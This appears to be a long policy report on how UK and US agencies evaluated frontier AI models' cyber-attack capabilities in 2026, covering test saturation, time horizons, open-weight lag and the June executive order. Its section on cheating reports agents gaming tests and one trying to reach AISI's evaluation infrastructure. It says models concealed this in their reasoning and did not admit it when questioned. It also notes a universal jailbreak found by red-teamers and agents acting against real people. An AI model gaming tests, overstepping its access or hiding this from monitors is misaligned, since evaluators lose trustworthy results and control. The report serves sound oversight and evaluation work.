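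To find out whether a model had reached its limit, McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply its score was still rising at the end of the test. They took the increase over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If y(B) is the score with budget B, the measure is

(y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

A gain of less than one percentage point counted as a plateau. By this standard, none of the ten models had levelled off on the capture-the-flag tasks, even at 50 million tokens, so each of those scores was a minimum. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model had stalled at a low level, and the newest had levelled off at a high one.

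The effect was much weaker in some other fields. Nearly doubling an already large budget on a set of software-engineering problems added 0.3 percentage points, and on a medical test every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's July 2026 plain-language account of this work, *More compute, more capability*, suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. In cyber tasks, it can run an attack, see what happens, correct any mistakes and try again.

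McFadyen and colleagues considered a task within a model's reach if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts. Later models had more of the capture-the-flag tasks within reach, solved those tasks more consistently and used fewer tokens to do it. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection of tests.

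A low token limit reduces scores most on the longest tasks, because it cuts them off first. For 78 of its cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The number of tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though tasks varied considerably around this trend. In an extreme case, The Last Ones, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who give every task the same small budget are therefore least likely to see success on long attacks, which concern governments most.

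### Time horizons and two estimates of growth

A percentage score is a poor way to track progress over several years because it depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. AISI therefore adopted METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in terms of how long tasks take humans. Evaluators assign each task a human completion time, run the model on all the tasks, and fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate.

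In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b describes how sharply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, so a horizon means little unless the evaluator also states the success rate. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

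UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens per task. That is, the model would succeed four times in five on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in AISI's suite.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, or two years at the earlier rate and about 14 months at the revised one.

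The difference between the two estimates is not a reliable measure of acceleration. The February figure covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The chart of the eight-month trend in AISI's December 2025 report goes back to 2022, so some of the difference may come from the choice of period. AISI had also called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter.

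The later estimate holds up fairly well when AISI leaves out any one model. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to 7.6- to 5.3-fold growth a year. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The human timings are less reliable. Only six tasks in AISI's suite take eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on them. Different experts might have been faster or slower, and a few new long tasks could change the time horizons of the strongest models.

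Both estimates also depend on the token limit. AISI kept it at 2.5 million so that it could compare new models with old ones, and acknowledged that this understated what the newer ones could do. In July 2026 AISI recalculated the horizons with 50 million tokens. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly two hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9, although AISI fitted the two trends to different sets of models.

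The direction of this correction is better supported than its size. In May 2026 the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably extrapolates beyond the tasks UK AISI had tested. UK AISI had also found that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon.

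## April to November 2026: models outgrow the tests

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so well on AISI's hardest cyber tests that the institute could no longer measure their full ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 a few weeks later. By September, models had also reached the ceiling of a public test from outside the institute.

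### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

By then, AISI's narrow suite had 95 capture-the-flag tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Every current frontier model had been able to solve all the basic tasks since at least February, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The leading models could therefore differ only on the advanced tasks, which AISI built with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular.

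AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, a year after a model first completed one. The model had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens for each. For the GPT-5.5 evaluation, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives averages on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

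The order of the top two models is not meaningful. Mythos Preview's score differed by 4.4 percentage points between the two evaluations, more than the 2.8 points separating it from GPT-5.5. Sampling error is larger still. With 30 expert tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, each average would have a standard error of about seven points. Both models lead GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 by at least 16 points, which is better evidence of a real difference.

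AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the advance was not confined to one developer. According to Digital Watch, AISI suggested that offensive skill might be a by-product of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, agencies need to run cyber tests on general-purpose models as well as those that developers train or sell for security work.

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. AISI's scores support the comparison, but the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about ability, since the public used GPT-5.5 with safeguards in place and attackers may take months to adopt a new tool. However, AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards,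 a single technique that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

### Ten attempts at a range

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI reported in April that the model completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview and reported in May that it also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

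| Model | Completed The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true rate | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | No |

AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones twice, then in May gave the figure as three. With ten attempts, one extra success raises the measured rate by ten percentage points.

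The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for small samples. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The newer Mythos Preview finished twice as often as GPT-5.5, but the true rate of either could lie anywhere between 31% and 60%. A direct comparison is just as inconclusive. If the models were equally able and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time.

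An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 30%. At roughly $120 per full-length attempt, this would cost about $5,000 per model, which a national agency can afford if it has time to run the attempts.

Ten attempts can be enough when a capability threshold depends only on whether a model can complete the attack at all, since one genuine success settles that. If all ten fail, the model may still be capable of the attack, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten times in a row about one time in 18.

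The two versions of Mythos Preview also complicate testing before release. UK AISI observed that a later iteration of a model can change estimates of what frontier models can do, even when the developer announces nothing new. An agency therefore needs to record exactly which checkpoint it tested and ask whether the public will receive the same one.

### When every answer is right

Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. UK AISI's narrow suite had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. According to AISI, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a low cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt under the same cap, and the sixth every time once the evaluators removed it.

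A perfect score sets only a minimum for a model's ability, which makes estimates of its time horizon unreliable. Under the simple curve described earlier, with b equal to 1, a 95% success rate on a 12-hour task, the longest in the suite, implies a 50% horizon of 228 hours. A 98% success rate implies 588 hours. Five attempts per task are far too few to detect that three-point difference, yet it more than doubles the estimate.

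Saturation also removes the early warning governments want from their tests. If one model scores 100%, its successor cannot score higher, even if it is much more capable. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which it released in June, scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Mythos 5 may have been only slightly more capable, or the tests may have had too few hard tasks to reveal a larger improvement.

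In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Worried about contamination from the model's training data, OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, according to its *Path to Astra*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, puts the model's score on the replacement at 39%. The drop could mean that the model had remembered some of the older cases, that the newer ones were harder, or both. GPT-6 Astra still did much better on the replacement than GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination cannot explain all of its lead.

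During the replacement test, the model also found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers. An agency that tests models on real software needs a disclosure procedure before testing begins, because an evaluation can reveal a security flaw in a product that millions of people use.

### Networks that nobody defends

AISI's ranges still had no defenders, so higher scores on them did not show what a model could do against a well-run network. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against one.

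A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone. An agent that could complete every step would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time, or 3% if the chance at each step were 10%. These figures are only an illustration, because real alerts are not independent and a security team has to act on them. An agent might also work more quietly than it does on an undefended range, where it has no reason to avoid notice.

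Private testers have looked at some of the missing skills separately. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September and reported average success rates of 100% in simulated network attacks and vulnerability research. In evasion, meaning the avoidance of defences, the model scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion scores could therefore still distinguish better models from worse ones after the other two categories had saturated. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

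In July, while AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one in 122 runs of seven models, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Developers decide whether AISI gets access to later models, which limits what it can publish about them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September that Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing.

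### A trial on AISI's own platform

AISI gathered some evidence about a defended environment by using frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform for two weeks. The models worked on a staging copy that was separate from the live platform and held no real data, but had identical detection systems. The engineers assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other people's data or credentials. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) compares three ways of using the models.

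The first approach was to give a commercial coding agent the platform's source code and ask for a security review. This took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems. Many of these problems were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design choices. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this approach took the most human time.

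In the second approach, an autonomous agent probed the running system from a researcher's starting position. In the third, a security researcher worked with the model, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand. Both approaches found the same serious misconfiguration, which let an ordinary user reach other people's work through a five-step chain. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this chain. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost under £1,000 in tokens. The engineers have since fixed the flaw.

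A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced monitoring system identified some of the more aggressive behaviour. Because "defended" can describe such different conditions, evaluators who add defences to a cyber range have to state which products they used and who was monitoring those products.

The trial had no comparison team of human testers working without a model, so it cannot show how much the models added. It was still clearly worth running as a way to find faults. An agency with its own test platform could repeat it cheaply if it set aside enough of its senior engineers' time to check the models' findings.

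### Cheating in cyber tests

A high score also means less if an agent can reach the flag by a route the task's designers did not intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, that pursues the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Evaluators need to define cheating carefully in cyber tests, where the model is supposed to break into the target but nothing else.

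The researchers used a language model to monitor each agent's reasoning and actions. They adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then compared its results with examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. The monitor could still miss cases, so the rates below, from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, are minimums. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

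| Model | Share of runs with a detected cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure represents 67 of 475 runs (five attempts at each of 95 tasks), with a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concluded that the details of a model's training strongly influence cheating.

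The agents' shortcuts included looking for published answers online and attacking parts of the test system instead of the intended target. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying, and eventually used an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

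Neither questioning the models nor reading their written reasoning reliably revealed cheating. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to write out its reasoning, wrote none in 87% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would break the rules and then took it anyway.

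These rates count attempted cheating, whereas the 0.3% and 4.8% that CAISI found in its old transcripts count successful cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its results. Without such a review, scores would be 8 to 14 percentage points too high if every run with a detected attempt had earned an undeserved flag. That error would be several times the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on expert tasks.

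Reviewing transcripts takes time, and evaluators have little before a release. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and warns that, in the worst case, cheating can invalidate a result. An agency that receives a score from a developer or contractor should therefore ask who read the transcripts, what share they read and which runs they excluded.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

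Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so once a government has measured a closed model's abilities, it wants to know how soon open-weight models will match them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI calculated the lag by matching each open-weight model with a closed one that performed about as well and comparing their release dates. It used 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using the full suite, by then 96 tasks, did not change the matches.

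GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier cyber model even at its release. The lag of 4 to 7 months describes the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind on long attacks.

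AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. An agent may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, which has little to do with its knowledge of hacking. AISI did not tune its agents for the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated their capabilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but this did not seriously hinder the evaluators.

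Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for a lower success rate.

AISI cautioned against using the lag of 4 to 7 months to predict when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, because it had measured how quickly open-weight models caught up with the closed models of late 2025 and February 2026, before the large jump in April. Counted from April, the same lag would have put an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026.

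### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, while Moonshot still controlled access to the model, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment covers only a selection of tests because the way the model was hosted ruled out others.

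One was ExploitBench, the public test on which GPT-6 Astra would score 100% two months later. Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model starts with a known vulnerability and earns credit for each stage it completes toward a full exploit. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

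| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The code execution result is much more reliable than any comparison of range completions. Kimi K3 succeeded at none of the 41 tasks, so the 95% interval for its true success rate extends only to about 9%, far below the American models' 49%. The evaluators had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

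Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's single success shows that a model whose weights anyone could soon download was able to carry out a whole attack on a small, undefended network. Its success rate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 40%. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, so its result on this range is consistent with the lag AISI had measured.

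UK AISI and CAISI also placed the models on one scale using a method inspired by item response theory. Examiners developed that theory to compare people who have answered different questions. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. On this scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance would rise to 91%. Kimi K3's position was less certain than the others' because it was based only on ExploitBench.

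### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, 2026, a month before the Kimi K3 assessment, the heads of six cyber agencies jointly warned business leaders that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). The agencies came from the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Both the NSA and CISA signed for the US.

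The agencies gave no supporting test results, but their claim about timing is consistent with AISI's measurements of the growth in frontier models' abilities and the delay before open-weight models catch up. They asked leaders to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with software that no longer receives updates, tighten access controls and rehearse for incidents. They conceded that none of this advice was new, but considered it more urgent because AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack.

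### Stopping rules, transcript tools and human uplift

AISI responded to the growing cost of testing with optstop, an open-source tool that it had listed among its updates by late September. AISI says the tool continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where an estimate is precise or stable.

The intervals above show the potential saving. Ten successes in ten attempts put the true rate between 72% and 100%, while five in ten put it between 24% and 76%, so extra attempts reduce uncertainty more on the second task. An evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks right biases it.

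In October AISI released another open-source tool, Transect, to help with the other bottleneck, reading transcripts. It helps evaluators follow what an agent did, choose which parts to examine closely and check their interpretations against the original record. This helps with the problem the cheating study exposed, because a person still makes the final judgement, based on the agent's actions rather than its account of them.

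NIST's testing centre turned to measuring uplift, the help that a model gives a person. On November 24 it published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026), which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. SI stands for super intelligence, a term that NIST (2026) had also adopted in a draft on attacks against AI systems. An earlier draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until March 31, 2026.

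In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how well the two groups do. If 40% of the people with the model complete a task and 20% of the others do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the group with the model did better because it contained better hackers.

Such a study can distinguish between two models that both solve every task in an autonomous test but differ in how much they help a beginner who cannot describe the target properly or recognise a wrong answer. The main obstacle is recruiting enough participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, researchers need about 80 people in each group, and several times as many if the true effect is half as large. Finding that many people with comparable skills can take longer than the few weeks an evaluator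 may have with a model before its release.

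## May to October 2026: which agency tests, and who sees the results

In the spring of 2026 Britain and the United States each had a civilian institute that tested unreleased models. In Britain, AISI continued to run the tests and published many of the results, with the NCSC as adviser and partner. The US government gave the NSA, an intelligence agency, the main responsibility for judging cyber capabilities, and classified the tests used to judge them.

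Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, through AISI, a civilian institute. The NSA was also using the model, although the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. AISI published its own evaluation of the model that month, so it served both British intelligence officials and the public.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

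On May 5, the US agency CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its total to five developers. The new agreements let it test the companies' models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. The other two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed with its predecessor in 2024 and had since renegotiated their terms to match CAISI's new directives, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

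By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many took place before release, so the total is a weak measure of CAISI's early access. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, where evaluators could build tests from secret information about real attackers and targets that they could not safely put on a company's servers. Staff from other agencies could join an evaluation, and they gave regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convened. The commerce secretary had also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, so a developer could deal with one civilian centre and the security agencies could work through it.

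### The order of June 2, clause by clause

Four weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a system for the testing and early release of frontier models, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department.

Under clause (a), the agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The clause sets no score and lists no tests or types of attack. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.

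The clause then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consultation with other officials. "Determination" could mean either setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has reached it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean the decision on particular models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes setting the threshold as the agencies' joint task. If both are right, the three agencies set the threshold together and the NSA director applies it.

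| Body | Designing the tests and the voluntary framework | Deciding whether a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint lead | Director decides |
| CISA | Joint lead | Director consulted |
| Treasury | Joint lead | No named role |
| National Cyber Director, a White House official | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Consulted | No named role |

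CAISI had more experience testing unreleased models than most of these bodies, but its parent, NIST, is not guaranteed a say on any individual model. The law firm Ropes & Gray said the choice of an intelligence agency to lead the evaluation of commercial AI was significant.

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also requires CISA to help government agencies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Designation can therefore give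 defenders a model sooner as well as delay its wider release.

The 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, not public release. If those partners have the model for several weeks before everyone else, officials have longer to study it before it is public. An earlier draft of the order asked for at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that lobbying brought the figure down.

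Under AISI's 2024 scheme, automated tests and the manual follow-up to a surprising result could take 28 days if done one after the other. AISI thought a large or worrying jump would justify several weeks of expert red-teaming as well, but a 30-day limit would leave only two days for it. Evaluators can run some of this work in parallel, but 90 days would have left room for all of it.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a new model. This limit applies only to section 3, and the order's general provisions leave the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, noted that the clause does not address export controls and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company cannot refuse the label,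 even though it can refuse to hand over its model. He complained that the NSA decides through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

In June, about ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the dispute was partly about a possible jailbreak. The government later lifted the restrictions. The benchmarking process was not due until August, so the controls did not depend on any designation under the order.

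Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' details, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The public release followed in July. No licensing rule required the delay, but a developer that has just seen a competitor withdraw its products has good reason to agree to such a request.

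### What is public about the August framework

A White House official announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Staff briefed invited companies the next day, and most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about those briefings.

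Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an account of the August 4 briefings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national-security risk. This is hard to reconcile with the order, which uses a measured cyber threshold to determine which models are covered. The classified benchmark may be more precise, but a developer still has to guess when to approach the government. One person involved said that officials were in effect relying on companies to know when they were building a new frontier model.

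Under the reported handling rules, the government would limit which employees could use a model during the 30-day review, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who had access. Officials from several offices would take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. Results from an earlier version are less likely to apply to the one people will use, which was a problem with the faulty early version of o1 in 2024. But testing later gives a developer less time to fix what the testers find. The America First Policy Institute also objected that the most capable systems could escape review. It wanted developers to disclose any system at or above the state of the art, whatever its stage of development, which would include a powerful model that a company uses internally for months and never releases.

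The framework excludes open-weight models, and its text bars any interpretation that would restrict them after release. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering extending the framework to them. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so a warning before release would be most useful for these models, but the programme does not cover them without such an extension.

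Companies in the programme commented on a draft of its rules, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting, so they were largely working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9. People in the industry were still unsure how to engage with the government and who would review a model. The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

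There is less evidence about how the government has used it. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He named no companies and did not say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased system. As Defense One noted, "access" could mean use through a company's own service, a copy inside a government system, or permission to test classified networks with the model. An agency needs more control over a new model to evaluate it than to use it. In September a US official described American review of new frontier models as an existing policy, which is better evidence that reviews were taking place but does not show what the reviewers found.

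### CAISI's reports after June

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. On June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials in a letter to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to publish as much of its research as possible.

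CAISI nevertheless kept publishing assessments of Chinese models. It released one of GLM-5.2, a model released on June 16. On July 23 it joined AISI in publishing the assessment of Kimi K3, more than a week before the framework was due. A report on GLM-5.3 followed that model's release in August. Either the halt did not cover Chinese models or officials relaxed it quickly.

The halt probably deprived the public of less information than the headlines suggested, because CAISI was already publishing little about American models. In NIST's list of the centre's announcements, every evaluation of a named model since September 2025 has been of a Chinese model. The last American models in the list are those the British and American institutes tested together in 2024. AISI was therefore the main source of published government measurements of the leading American models in 2026.

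CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn, its third name in three years. Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre's remit, as published by NIST, is to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the intelligence community on methods and tests. The NSA and its partners still run the classified process.

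### The dispute over British access

AISI's position as the main public source depended on access from American companies. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving AISI access beforehand, although it had given access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. According to eWeek, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still collaborating closely with the company.

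According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the company gave no public explanation, and some suspected it was falling into line with the Trump administration. The suspicion became more plausible three weeks later. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

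If it was a policy, it was a recent one, since AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April. It does fit the June order, which gives the US government up to 30 days with a covered model before any other trusted partner receives it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. A British evaluator who has to wait for the American review may get a few days at most with the model before its release.

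On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times carried the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), noting that the White House and the companies had not immediately responded. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra came from a version with its cyber safeguards disabled, which AISI could get only with OpenAI's help. The results do not show whether AISI received the model before its public release.

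### What a government can reasonably keep secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A benchmark built from intelligence about real attackers would reveal what the government knows if it became public. Publication could also let developers game the tests, which is why AISI keeps details of its methods confidential. If a threshold were published, a developer could tune a model to score just below it.

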